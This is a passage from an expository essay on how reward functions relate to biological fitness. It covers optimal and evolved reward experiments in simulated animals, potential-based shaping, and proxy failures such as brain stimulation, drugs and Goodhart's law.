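Only the change in food per peck was statistically significant in the raw data, but all three selection estimates were, with p = 0.004. To get an estimate, Borgstede and Anselme calculated what a bird's behaviour on day 4 would have been if it had found food no faster than on day 1. They subtracted this from its actual behaviour and attributed the difference to selection. If b₂ is the behaviour on day 4, and C₁ and C₂ are the rates at which the bird found food on the two days, the estimate works out as:

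b₂ × (1 − C₁ / C₂)

The estimate must be positive whenever a bird finds food faster on day 4, and all nine birds did. The three significant results therefore reflect the same improvement in the rate of finding food. The average rate doubled, from 0.03 to 0.06, so the estimates are close to half of the day 4 figures. One pigeon's time on the food side fell from 0.89 to 0.48, yet the method still produces a positive selection estimate of 0.12 for that behaviour.

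Borgstede and Anselme acknowledge that the three estimates are correlated and can't be added together. Each estimate is the change that selection would have caused if it had acted on one behaviour alone. They also state that the covariance-based law is a mathematical identity, which no experiment can test. The calculation doesn't include the effect of food on fitness, so the pigeons' behaviour couldn't have been evidence against the theory's central idea.

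*The Covariance Based Law of Effect* (Borgstede and Luque, 2021) presents the law as a fundamental principle of behaviour. Borgstede and Anselme compare it to Newton's second law, F = ma, which also makes no predictions without a specific model. This defence is reasonable, but physicists can calculate the force of gravity on a planet without observing how the planet accelerates. The multilevel model likewise needs a value for reinforcing power that doesn't come from observing what animals learn.

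### The choice of population and environment

Reinforcing power is the slope of a regression, so its value depends on which animals the researcher includes and where they live.

One option is to measure fitness in the animal's present environment. Suppose experimenters keep a laboratory mouse well fed and never let it breed. Sugar from a spout then has no effect on the mouse's survival or number of descendants, so by this definition the sugar has no reinforcing power. The mouse still learns to run to the spout, and the model must attribute all of that learning to δ. On this reading, the theory fails to explain one of the most familiar examples of reinforcement.

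The other choice, which Borgstede adopts, is the environment in which the species evolved. Skinner made a related point when he wrote that natural selection prepares an organism "only for a future that resembles the selecting past" (reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 11*). On this reading, sugar reinforces the mouse's behaviour because sugar predicted survival among its ancestors. This explains why sugar is a reinforcer, and it implies that events with larger effects on ancestral fitness should be stronger reinforcers today.

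But nobody can run the regression on populations that died out long ago. A researcher might see mice work for sugar, infer that sugar once mattered for fitness, and then use that inference to explain why mice work for it. This would reintroduce Meehl's circularity problem.

Measurements in the wild could remove the circularity for some species. If an extra gram of insects improves a young bird's survival twice as much as an extra gram of seeds, the theory predicts that insects are twice as reinforcing, and an experimenter could test this in the laboratory. For the test to be valid, the wild population would have to live much as its ancestors did. The regression would also have to separate the effect of food from that of good health, because healthy birds may both find more food and survive better for other reasons.

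A successful test would support the idea that evolution set the strength of reinforcers, an idea Burgos could accept. *Why Do Individuals Seek Information?* argues that natural selection favours any mechanism that moves behaviour in the direction of its covariance with a fitness predictor, because animals with such a mechanism do better on average. This argument holds whether or not the mechanism selects among behaviours. Gardner warns that a covariance does not always represent selection, even though every kind of selection can be written as one. In the food patch example, the covariance of 0.7 describes what the animal has experienced. Whether its later behaviour shifts by 0.07 depends on how it learns. The equation would hold even if the animal learned nothing, because δ accounts for any difference.

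## Why evolution rewards things other than fitness

The covariance-based law of effect proposes that events reinforce behaviour because they predict fitness. Fitness itself would be hard to learn from, even though on this account it would seem to be the perfect reinforcer. If evolution had given mice a reward signal for each surviving pup and none for sugar, a mouse would have to feed itself for weeks before its first reward, and it could hardly tell which of its thousands of earlier actions had helped. A reward for sugar gives a mouse something to learn from every day. How good a reward function is therefore depends on the learner as well as on what contributes to fitness.

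### The optimal reward function

Singh and colleagues turned this idea into a definition. Take a learner with a fixed learning rule, fixed senses and a fixed lifespan, and a range of environments in which it might live, each with some probability. Give the learner a reward function r and let it live one life in an environment E. This produces a history h, the full record of what it observed and did. A fitness function F then gives the history a score, such as the amount of food eaten. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest expected score:

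r* = arg max over r of E[F(h)]

The expectation is taken over both the choice of environment and the chance events within each life. The learner uses only the reward r during its life, and fitness F plays a part only after that life ends.

One candidate is to reward fitness directly, so that the rewards over a lifetime add up to F(h). If the search includes this candidate, the optimal reward function does at least as well on average, because it has the highest average of all the candidates. It can still do worse in some environments. Suppose that rewarding fitness directly leads to a score of 12 in half the environments and 2 in the others, while rewarding exploration leads to 9 in all of them. Rewarding exploration has the higher average, 9 compared with 7, but does worse in the environments where rewarding fitness leads to 12.

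This guarantee is true by definition, so it doesn't show whether any other reward does strictly better. No other reward would do better for a learner with enough time, an unchanging environment and a learning rule certain to find the best policy, because that learner would end up maximising fitness if rewarded for it. The two experiments that Singh and colleagues reported in 2010 used learners with too little time or a false picture of the world.

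### Rewarding play with boxes

In the first experiment, a simulated animal lives on a 6 × 6 grid, which barriers divide into four rooms. Two of the four corners contain a box. The boxes' positions vary between environments but stay the same throughout a life. When the animal opens a closed box, the box stays half-open for one step, and the animal must eat the food on that step, before the box opens fully and the food escapes. An open box closes again with a probability of 0.1 per step. Each meal adds 1 to fitness and leaves the animal full for one step before it becomes hungry again.

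The animal learned by ε-greedy Q-learning. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and the state of the boxes. For each function, they tried several learning and exploration rates and kept the best result. In one condition, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, a life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half, so the animal could not add to its fitness during that half.

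| State | Best function, food throughout | Best function, food in second half only | Best fitness-based function, food in second half only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Full, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other open | 0.2 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
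| Hungry, one box open, other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Both of the best functions reward opening boxes as well as eating. When food came only in the second half of the animal's life, opening a box while hungry raised its reward from −0.05 to −0.01 for one step. The animal therefore spent the first half learning where the boxes were and how to get between them. When food appeared, it began eating at close to its full rate.

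The fitness-based function gives a hungry animal a reward of −0.01 whatever it does, so the animal learned nothing about boxes in the first 10,000 steps. It didn't begin learning that boxes mattered until food appeared, so it had less of its life left to use that knowledge.

The best functions also led animals to run back and forth between the boxes. This got them more food because an open box takes ten steps on average to close, and walking to the other box usually takes fewer. Animals with the fitness-based function mostly waited beside one box. Some functions rewarded opening boxes too much, and their animals kept both boxes open even more of the time but did not stop to eat.

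In an earlier experiment, described in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) searched 3,240 reward functions for animals in a grid world with food in one corner and water in another. Water itself added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty animal could not eat. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one gave a lower reward for being thirsty than for not being thirsty. The best penalty for thirst was only 0.04. With a much larger penalty, the animals drank so often that they ate too little.

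The need for boxes or water is built into the reward function, but each animal has to learn where the boxes or water are. Similarly, the mouse is born with a taste for sugar but has to learn about the tone.

### Foraging with a false model

In the second 2010 experiment, the animal had more computing power and a mistaken assumption. Its world was a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. When the animal ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors, chosen at random. The animal could see a worm only when it was on the same square. It lived for 10,000 steps, and each worm it ate added 1 to its fitness.

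This animal counted what had followed each action in each state, estimated probabilities from the counts, and chose the best action according to those estimates. The method assumes that the current observation contains everything relevant to what happens next. That assumption is false here because the next worm is never in the corridor where the animal has just eaten, and the animal doesn't observe where it last ate.

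Singh and colleagues compared three reward functions over 200 environments:

| Reward | Mean number of worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only (fitness-based) | 1.086 |
| None, so the animal acted at random | 60.51 |
| Eating, plus actions not taken recently | 408.70 |

With the fitness-based reward, the animal typically ate one worm and then got stuck. Suppose it found that worm in the top corridor. It then estimated some chance of finding another there, and each wasted visit lowered that estimate, but never to zero. It also assumed that an action it had never tried would leave it where it was. The top corridor could therefore remain the only place where it expected food, even though no worm would appear there until it had eaten one somewhere else. Moving at random worked far better because it took the animal into the other corridors.

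The best reward function was 0.147 for having just eaten plus 0.989 × (1 − 1/c), where c is the number of steps since the animal last took the same action in the same state. The term 1 − 1/c is 0 after one step, 0.5 after two and 0.99 after a hundred. This reward function made the animal search the corridors systematically all its life. The animal still expected worms in the wrong places, but the bonus for actions it had not taken recently outweighed those expectations.

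The comparison is slightly unfair to the fitness-based reward, because calculating c requires a record of the animal's past actions, which the other animals did not have. Part of the gain probably came from this memory, and an animal rewarded only for eating might have done well if it could remember where it had just eaten. This fits Singh and colleagues' conclusion that a major function of rewards other than fitness is to make up for the learner's limitations.

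### Shaping rewards

Engineers also add extra rewards to speed up learning, but they usually want the learner to end up with the same policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the learner moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of:

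γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

These shaping rewards don't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, a designer can't guarantee this for any other kind of added reward.

For example, a shaping reward for opening boxes might use a potential of 0.2 while a box is half-open and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.99. Half-opening a box earns the animal 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198. Opening it fully on the next step loses 0.2, which is also worth 0.198 when discounted by one step. The two cancel, so an animal that plays with boxes all day gains nothing overall from the shaping reward.

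Shaping rewards can still help early in learning. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization Are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that a Q-learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that uses the potentials as its initial value estimates. Experience then replaces those estimates, and the effect wears off.

The fitness-based function in the table of boxes uses this kind of help. It lowers every reward by 0.01, which is equivalent to adding a shaping reward with a potential of 1 in every state, since 0.99 × 1 − 1 = −0.01. The animal's estimates all start near zero, so an action it has tried without finding food soon has a lower estimate than the untried actions, and the animal explores. Functions that gave a hungry animal a reward of exactly zero did not encourage exploration in this way and did much worse.

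A temporary incentive isn't enough in either of the 2010 experiments. In the boxes world, the reward for opening boxes had to last through 10,000 steps without food. In the corridors, the animal's false estimates made returning to the wrong place look like the best policy. A shaping reward would not have changed which policy looked best, so the animal needed a reward that changed this permanently.

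### An animal that misjudges its chances

In *Information, evolution and utility* (2006), the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels reached a similar conclusion from a model without learning. They asked why people get utility from eating and sex instead of only from having descendants. In economics, utility is what an agent's choices maximise, so the utility function here plays the role of a reward function.

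In the model, an animal decides whether to accept an option, such as a risky meal. It survives to reproduce with probability p if it accepts and q if it refuses. It can't observe p or q, so it has to estimate the true difference between them, Δ = p − q, from what it sees. Its estimate is δ. Surviving to reproduce has a utility of 1, and the meal itself has a utility of y, whether or not the animal survives. The animal eats when y + δ is greater than zero.

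Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best y satisfies:

E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

Whenever the animal is undecided, eating and refusing should on average be equally good for its fitness. Suppose that when the animal estimates the difference as δ, the true difference averages 0.1 + 0.5δ. If the animal thinks eating would lower its chance of success by 0.1, eating actually raises it by 0.05 on average. An animal that gets no pleasure from food would refuse the meal and be worse off. The best amount of pleasure is y = 0.2, because the animal is then undecided when its estimate is −0.2, which is where the true difference averages zero.

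This reward corrects the animal's error in close decisions, not its average error. If the animal's estimate is usually around 0.4, where the true difference is only 0.3, it overrates eating most of the time. It still does best with a reward that makes it eat more. The overestimates do no harm because eating is the right choice in those cases anyway, and the reward corrects the cases in which the animal would wrongly refuse.

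If the animal's estimates are right, the best y is zero. For an agent that fully understands how its world works, wanting only descendants is strictly better than also wanting food and sex, because any extra reward would sometimes tip a decision the wrong way. By the same reasoning, an action needs a reward only for the part of its value that the agent doesn't already understand. Courtship needs no reward of its own if the animal enjoys sex and knows that courtship leads to it.

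Evolution can't easily give animals a full understanding of how their choices affect fitness. If some animals like carrots slightly more than others do, selection can favour the better level of liking, however complicated the effects of carrots on health. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects would take far more trial and error. An animal can't learn such facts for itself in time either. Samuelson and Swinkels cite the economist Arthur Robson's point that an individual has too few offspring to learn from. It might try a new food hundreds of times, but it won't have hundreds of litters to compare.

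Their model also explains why a reward might depend on options the animal did not take. A person may know a lot about the day's dangers when deciding whether to hunt, but knows little about whether a famine is coming when deciding whether to eat a steak in front of them. One fixed reward for steak can't suit both decisions. If leaving a visible steak uneaten is unpleasant, the person will eat it but can still weigh the dangers of hunting sensibly. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why people find cashews hard to resist on the table but easy to leave in the cupboard.

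*The evolution of decision and experienced utility* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) gives a similar explanation of why people routinely expect their choices to bring more satisfaction than they do. Both papers show that such quirks could be useful, but not that evolution produced them for this reason. The 2006 result also relies on the assumption that the animal uses a single rule to interpret all its information. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that this is unrealistic but argue that any brain has fewer rules than situations to apply them to.

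### Populations that evolve their own rewards

Samuelson and Swinkels solve for the best reward, and Singh and colleagues test many candidates and keep the best. But evolution has to find its reward functions through mutation and inheritance. Ackley and Littman (1992) were among the first to simulate this, in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*. Their creatures lived on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Each creature had two small neural networks. The action network controlled the creature's movements and could learn. The evaluation network rated how good the creature's situation was. It was inherited from the creature's parents and never changed during the creature's life. When the rating improved from one step to the next, the creature became more likely to repeat what it had just done.

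The evaluation network rates situations, so it is closer to an inborn value function than to a reward function. The learning signal is the difference between two successive ratings. This has the form of a shaping reward, although there was no other reward for it to supplement.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) report in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* that the original study found that populations with both learning and evolution lasted longest, but it included no statistical tests and left out many of its settings. They rebuilt its world and ran 4,000 trials for each kind of population, stopping any trial that reached 2,000 steps.

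| Population | Mean survival in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Neither (fixed networks) | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Networks with both learning and evolution still lasted longest, but learning alone achieved most of the improvement over fixed networks, without any inherited goals. Adding evolution to learning extended survival by about 61 steps, and some of that may have come from inheriting a better action network instead of better goals. Changing the kind of learner had a larger effect. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of adjustable rules, populations with both learning and evolution lasted 1,277 steps on average. Rule-based populations that only learned lasted 1,149 steps, longer than neural-network populations with both learning and evolution.

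Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, also simulated creatures with an inborn system for evaluating their own actions. They argued that such a system must evolve together with the behaviour it evaluates.

Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, searched the same world of food and water with a better, evolutionary method called genetic programming, in which small programs mutate and compete. Each program was a reward function. Given only hunger and thirst as inputs, the winning program outperformed the best of the 3,240 functions from the earlier search, because it could use any number rather than only those on a fixed list. Adding the animal's position as an input improved the result slightly. Adding up to four meaningless random inputs slowed the search only a little, so evolution could find the relevant variables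 by itself.

Niekum still had a fitness function to rank the candidates. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, removed it. Their simulated animals gained energy by eating and lost it by moving or simply staying alive. An animal with little energy was more likely to die, and one with plenty was more likely to have a child. Each child started with a random policy and learned by reinforcement, using a reward function of the form:

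reward = w₁ × food eaten + 0.01 × w₂ × force of movement

Each agent inherited the weights w₁ and w₂ from its parent with small random changes. Both weights started near zero. Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times, for 300 to 400 generations each.

Food became rewarding in all five runs, with most final values of w₁ above 4. The weight on movement became slightly negative in three runs, as one would expect if moving uses energy, but strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a liking for movement gets newborns to explore before they have found any food. This is plausible and resembles the reward for playing with boxes. However, mutation alone eventually pushes weights towards the extremes in their simulation, so two runs out of five are weak evidence that enjoying movement was an advantage.

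The reward weights that evolved also depended on the environment. When food was plentiful, the weights stayed small, apparently because animals could survive no matter what they found rewarding. When the food kept moving to a different part of the world, the weight on movement was mostly negative in all five runs.

The oddest result came from adding a poisonous food that lowered an animal's energy. In most runs the animals evolved a positive reward for eating it, though smaller than the one for normal food. The reward for a third food, harmless but low in energy, ranged from negative to positive. Samuelson and Swinkels's model suggests why these rewards might have persisted. A reward matters only when it changes a decision, and an animal busy seeking normal food may seldom face a close choice about whether to eat poison. An evolved reward function can therefore be reliable about the most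 important things but almost arbitrary about the rest. By contrast, the search in the 2010 boxes experiment tested all 54,000 candidate reward functions.

### Rewarding fitness through kinship

In *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) propose rewarding fitness itself, which evolution did not do. They point out that when many animals evolve together, each one's best behaviour depends on the others, so an evolved reward function is always going out of date. Simulating evolution and learning at once also takes a lot of computation. They replace the evolved rewards with a fixed reward based on shared genes.

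At every step, an agent's reward is the sum of its kinship with every living agent, itself included. Kinship is the fraction of genes two agents share. An agent with two living offspring that each share half its genes, and a more distant relative that shares a quarter, receives 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2.25. When an agent dies, it receives a final reward for all the later steps at which its genes will still exist in others, with distant steps counting for less. The learning algorithm estimates this final reward from the values of the agent's surviving relatives.

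In the first test, five families of agents lived on a grid, and members of each family were genetically identical. Agents had to eat to survive and could reproduce once they had stored enough food. They could also attack each other, and a killer took half its victim's food. The agents first learned to survive and to attack everyone they met. Then they gathered enough food to reproduce, and as families grew, violence within them increased and lives became shorter. Next they learned to spare their relatives, and average lifespan reached its peak. Finally, lifespans fell but the population grew, as agents too old to reproduce began letting younger relatives kill and eat them without fighting back.

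Abrantes and colleagues compared their method with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that tries random sets of network weights and moves towards those that score well. Agents trained with the kinship reward lived longer and formed larger populations. When the researchers put the two best families from each method in the same world, the CMA-ES families consistently died out quickly. But CMA-ES also scored its candidates by family size, so the test compared two ways of pursuing almost the same goal. It did not compare a reward for fitness with a reward for things like food. CMA-ES was also not designed for a world in which competitors are learning too.

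In a second test, agents had 32 genes and needed a partner to reproduce, so kinship could take any of 33 values from 0 to 1. Training steadily improved how well the founders' genes survived, and the agents seem to have learned to meet at a particular place when they were ready to breed.

No animal could have this reward function, because it would have to count copies of its own genes in every other living individual, even after its death. Abrantes and colleagues accept that the reward is possible only in a simulation. They also say that, although it is always aligned with fitness, it may not be the optimal reward in Singh and colleagues' sense. They used a denser version of it in the second test, to speed up training, and in the runs that produced the four stages of family life.

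## How reward and fitness come apart

A reward function that differs from fitness can still improve fitness, depending on the environment. In the corridor experiment, animals that got a bonus for actions they hadn't taken recently kept finding worms, while animals rewarded only for eating usually got stuck after the first. If the worm always came back in the same corridor, an animal rewarded only for eating could find it once and keep returning. The bonus would keep sending the other animal down empty corridors, because it can be more than six times as large as the reward for eating.

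### A test for a failed proxy

A gap between reward and fitness is harmful if moving the reward function closer to fitness would raise the learner's expected fitness, given the same senses, learning rule and present environment. In that case, the original reward is a failed proxy. The gap is useful if the same change would lower expected fitness, and harmless if it would make no difference. For example, a taste for poison is harmless in an animal that never encounters any.

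Abrantes and colleagues use a different standard, calling a reward function aligned if maximising it leads to maximum fitness. A reward given only for eating meets that standard in the corridors, because its total over a lifetime is the animal's fitness. It still produced only one worm, because the animal was poor at maximising it.

Whether a reward counts as a failed proxy also depends on whether we hold the animal's senses fixed. Suppose half the sweet drinks in a mouse's cage contain sugar and half contain saccharin, which has no calories, and the mouse can't tell them apart. No reward function could favour sugar alone. If sweetness were less rewarding, the mouse would waste less effort on saccharin but also get fewer calories from sugar. Sweetness is a failed proxy here only if the average benefit of a sweet drink is less than the effort of getting it.

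### When the environment changes

Teichmann, Alonso and Broom (2015) note in *A Reward-driven Model of Darwinian Fitness* that evolutionary models usually assume that more reward means more fitness. Even if that held for everything an animal's ancestors encountered, it may not hold for something new.

Newly hatched herring gulls peck at a parent's bill, which is yellow with a red spot, and the parent brings up food. In 1950 Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck reported that a thin red rod with three white bands drew about a quarter more pecks than a realistic model of a gull's head. Biologists call such an exaggerated trigger a supernormal stimulus. The experiment measured an inborn response, not learning from reward. The chicks' preference is harmless in the wild because no gull has a bill like that.

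A similar response can be harmful when people leave out objects that trigger it. In 1983 Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with brown beer bottles, whose colour and dimpled glass resemble a female's wing cases. They set out four bottles and saw six males mount them. A male less attracted to bottles would have more time for females, so the attraction reduces his fitness.

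It is harder to judge whether a strong taste for sugar now reduces fitness. This taste helped animals store energy when food was scarce, but it now leads many people to overeat. Rats do the same. In 1976 Anthony Sclafani and Deleri Springer gave adult rats a choice of supermarket foods as well as their usual chow, and over two months these rats gained more than twice as much weight as rats given only chow. Overeating is clearly bad for health, and obesity can reduce fertility, but much of the harm from diabetes and heart disease comes after people have had their children.

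### When something triggers the signal directly

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in the brains of 15 rats and placed each rat in a box with a lever that switched on a weak current. The four rats with electrodes in a region called the septal area spent between 75 and 92 per cent of their time responding when the lever worked. When the experimenters turned off the current, this dropped to about 20 per cent or less. One rat pressed the lever more than 7,500 times in 12 hours. The current seems to have acted as a reward, although it brought no food, water or mate.

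In 1965, Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave hungry rats a short daily session with two levers, one for food and one for brain stimulation. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the session on stimulation that they ate too little to survive. A rat indifferent to the stimulation would have lived longer, so this is the clearest failure among the proxies considered here.

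Randolph Nesse and Kent Berridge argued in 1997 that purified drugs and fast delivery methods such as injection are too recent for humans to have evolved to cope with them. A drug that causes pleasure gives the brain a false signal of a fitness benefit. They also warned that drugs that block anxiety or low mood can remove a useful defence.

A drug that releases dopamine might do more than imitate a large reward. In the temporal-difference update, the prediction error shrinks as the learner comes to expect the reward. In 2004 David Redish proposed that cocaine and similar drugs add a surge that prediction cannot cancel, so that the error never falls below some amount D. Suppose D is 0.5 and the drug brings no other reward. With the same learning rate of 0.5 as in the mouse example, the value of a cue that predicts the drug grows by 0.25 every time:

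| Number of trials | Value of a cue for sugar | Value of a cue for the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 5.00 |

In the model, the drug starts out less attractive than sugar but eventually overtakes any ordinary reward. The model also predicts that drugs prevent blocking. If a light already predicts cocaine and experimenters add a sound, the prediction error is still positive, so the animal should learn about the sound too. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in rats in 2007 and found that the first cue did block learning about the second. Prediction must therefore reduce the error from cocaine more than the simple model assumes, though a drug could still distort learning in other ways.

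### When the act loses its effect

Sweetness normally comes with calories, but saccharin passes through the body without supplying any. In 1950 Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby showed that hungry rats still learn to choose the maze arm that leads to a saccharin solution. This reward is a failed proxy for fitness when a rat has nothing else to eat, but a few sips make little difference to the fitness of a rat that also has plenty of chow.

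People often choose sweeteners because they have few or no calories. Their goal then differs from the evolved function of the taste receptor. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) call this "proxy appropriation", because a conscious person exploits a failure at the level of the receptor. Their example is aspartame, which binds to the same receptor as sugar and tastes about 200 times as sweet.

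Contraception separates sex from pregnancy, and writers on AI often use it as an example of a mind pursuing a proxy that no longer serves its original purpose. But other rewards also encourage reproduction. Many people want children, enjoy caring for them and stop using contraception to have them. Contraception also lets parents space births and invest more in each child, so having fewer children does not necessarily mean having fewer descendants.

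Evidence from at least one rich country suggests that small families reduce fitness. In a 2012 study, Anna Goodman and colleagues followed the descendants of about 14,000 people born in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929. Children and grandchildren from smaller families did better at school and earned more, but they did not have enough extra children to make up for the smaller number in the first generation. A stronger desire for children would therefore probably have raised fitness, so people's rewards fail the test as a proxy for fitness. People do want children as well as sex, and that desire also evolved, but they usually want a few children rather than as many descendants as possible.

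### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* attributes the better-known version to Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four ways this can happen, and each has a counterpart in reward.

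The **regressional** variant occurs because choosing the highest score also selects for luck or error. Suppose a fruit's sweetness equals its calorie content plus unrelated variation of the same size, both following a bell curve. A fruit 3 units sweeter than average will then, on average, be only 1.5 units higher in calories. The sweetest fruit tends to have fewer calories than its sweetness suggests, but it is still the best choice, so this variant alone doesn't make sweetness a failed proxy.

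**Extremal** failures occur when pursuing a high score leads to cases outside the range where the proxy worked. The gull chicks' red rod is an example, since no real bill is that striking.

In the **causal** case, an action raises the proxy without raising the thing it stands for. Each time Olds and Milner's rats pressed the lever, they raised their reward signal without raising their fitness.

In adversarial cases, another party benefits from producing the proxy that triggers reward. The fruit of *Pentadiplandra brazzeana*, a West African shrub, contains a protein hundreds of times sweeter than sugar by weight. The protein may attract animals that spread the plant's seeds but get few calories in return.

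John and colleagues think the last two are functionally the same, because in both, something changes the world in a way that raises the proxy. They regard the first two as errors of inference, which matter once an animal or machine acts on them.

### A general theory of proxy failure

In 1902 the French colonial government in Hanoi tried to control rats by paying residents one cent for each tail. Residents delivered thousands, but officials soon noticed live rats without tails, and some people had begun breeding rats for the bounty. John and colleagues use the story to introduce a theory meant to cover governments, companies, animals and brains. In this theory, a "regulator" (the government) has a goal (fewer rats) and rewards or selects "agents" (the residents) according to a proxy (tails).

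Regulators need proxies because they often can't observe their goals directly, can't foresee every consequence of an action, and have to rank their options, which usually requires a single scale. There is pressure towards failure when the proxy has consequences for the agents and can be raised in some way that doesn't equally serve the goal. For example, when there was a bounty on rat tails, people could get more tails by catching rats, which reduced the number of rats, or by breeding them, which increased it.

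The theory doesn't predict that every proxy will fail. If cheating harms the regulator too much, the regulator may change the proxy or disappear. John and colleagues expect failure to be more likely in more complex systems, but say this hypothesis still needs rigorous testing. They also have no formal model of the mechanism they think all their cases share.

In one account of the brain, the regulator is a circuit that sets priorities among behaviours, and the agents are neural representations of actions and stimuli that compete for attention, time and energy. Dopamine signals and synapse strengths are proxies for value, and they can fail without the representations intending anything. For example, a drug strengthens the representations connected with taking it, and repeated use can also reduce sensitivity to dopamine. The user then needs larger doses, while other activities lose some of their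 appeal.

This explains how addiction can arise without any part of the brain deliberately gaming the reward signal. But calling dopamine a proxy for value doesn't distinguish drugs that raise the reward signal from drugs that force the prediction error upwards. The brain should eventually learn to predict the effect of the first kind, but it may never learn to predict the effect of the second, as in Redish's model. John and colleagues say the goal can be fitness, utility or wellbeing. Contraception can increase wellbeing while reducing fitness, so whether a proxy has failed may depend on which goal one picks.

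Jakob Kapeller and colleagues, in a commentary published with the article, object that a proxy can be bad even if no feedback makes it worse. Beer bottles are an example, since beetles' attraction to them did not cause people to throw them away. Sugar fits the theory better, because people grow, refine and advertise it in response to other people's liking for it. The pursuit of sweetness thus helped create the environment in which sweetness is a poor guide.

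### Whether evolution has a goal

Several other commentators question whether natural selection can be a regulator with a goal. The biologist David Haig points out that natural selection isn't an intentional agent, and that success is apparent only afterward. In his view, fitness is not a proxy for anything. The philosopher Tuomas Pernu asks who decides what counts as failure. An addict's dopamine system may be working exactly as it should, even if the result is bad for the person. Pernu adds that natural selection itself can't undergo proxy failure, because it takes no part in the competition.

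John and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, saying that they treat organisms and other systems as if they had goals because doing so is useful, whether or not anything represents those goals. This is reasonable as long as the goal is clear, but the biologist Peter Nonacs shows how easily a mistake about the goal can create an apparent failure. One of the article's examples is a peahen that prefers males with huge tails, even though such tails make her sons less likely to survive. Suppose her sons are half as likely to reach adulthood but father three times as many chicks if they do. She will have 1.5 times as many grandchildren as a peahen with a different preference, so the tail is a good proxy for fitness even though it is a poor one for health.

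A reward function is a failed proxy for fitness if a different one would have given the animal higher expected fitness. This test doesn't require evolution to have a goal, since a rat that starves beside a working food lever has low fitness whether or not anything intended it to eat. It also doesn't imply that the rat, or a person who uses contraception, has made a mistake.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie proposes a way to judge rewards without reference to fitness. He thinks the link between rewards and fitness is purely historical, so a person's goals have to be defined by patterns of reward over time. An addictive reward produces only a temporary preference, such as choosing a drink tonight and regretting it tomorrow. By this standard, a lasting preference for a small family is an ordinary goal, even if it reduces fitness.

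### What limits the damage

Most animals with access to sugar don't eat until they die, partly because food becomes less rewarding as they fill up. In 2014 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin built this into a reward function. The body has an ideal level of energy, water and so on, and "drive" measures its distance from those levels. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces drive:

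r = D(before) − D(after)

To take a simple case, let the ideal energy level be 10 and let drive be the square of the distance from it. A drink of sugar adds 2 units:

| Energy before | Energy after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 8 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 12 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

An animal can't increase its total reward by starving itself to enjoy its next meal more. Letting its energy fall from 10 to 4 gives a reward of −36, and the later recovery adds only 36γ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and one step between them, the net reward is −3.6. In general, the total discounted reward is the starting drive minus (1 − γ) times the discounted sum of all later drives, so maximising reward means keeping the body close to its ideal state. If γ also multiplied the drive after each outcome, the formula would be a pure shaping reward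 and would not change which policy is best.

This doesn't protect an animal from every false signal. The brain needs to reward food before digestion is complete, so Keramati and Gutkin suggest that it estimates the food's effect from taste and smell. If sweetness predicts 2 units of energy, saccharin gives the hungry animal in the table a reward of 20, the same as sugar. They also add a bonus for very tasty food to explain overeating. With a bonus of 5, the drink at an energy level of 10 has a reward of 1 instead of −4, so the animal drinks it. Direct brain stimulation may not fill any need, which would explain why Olds and Milner's rats did not quickly become full.

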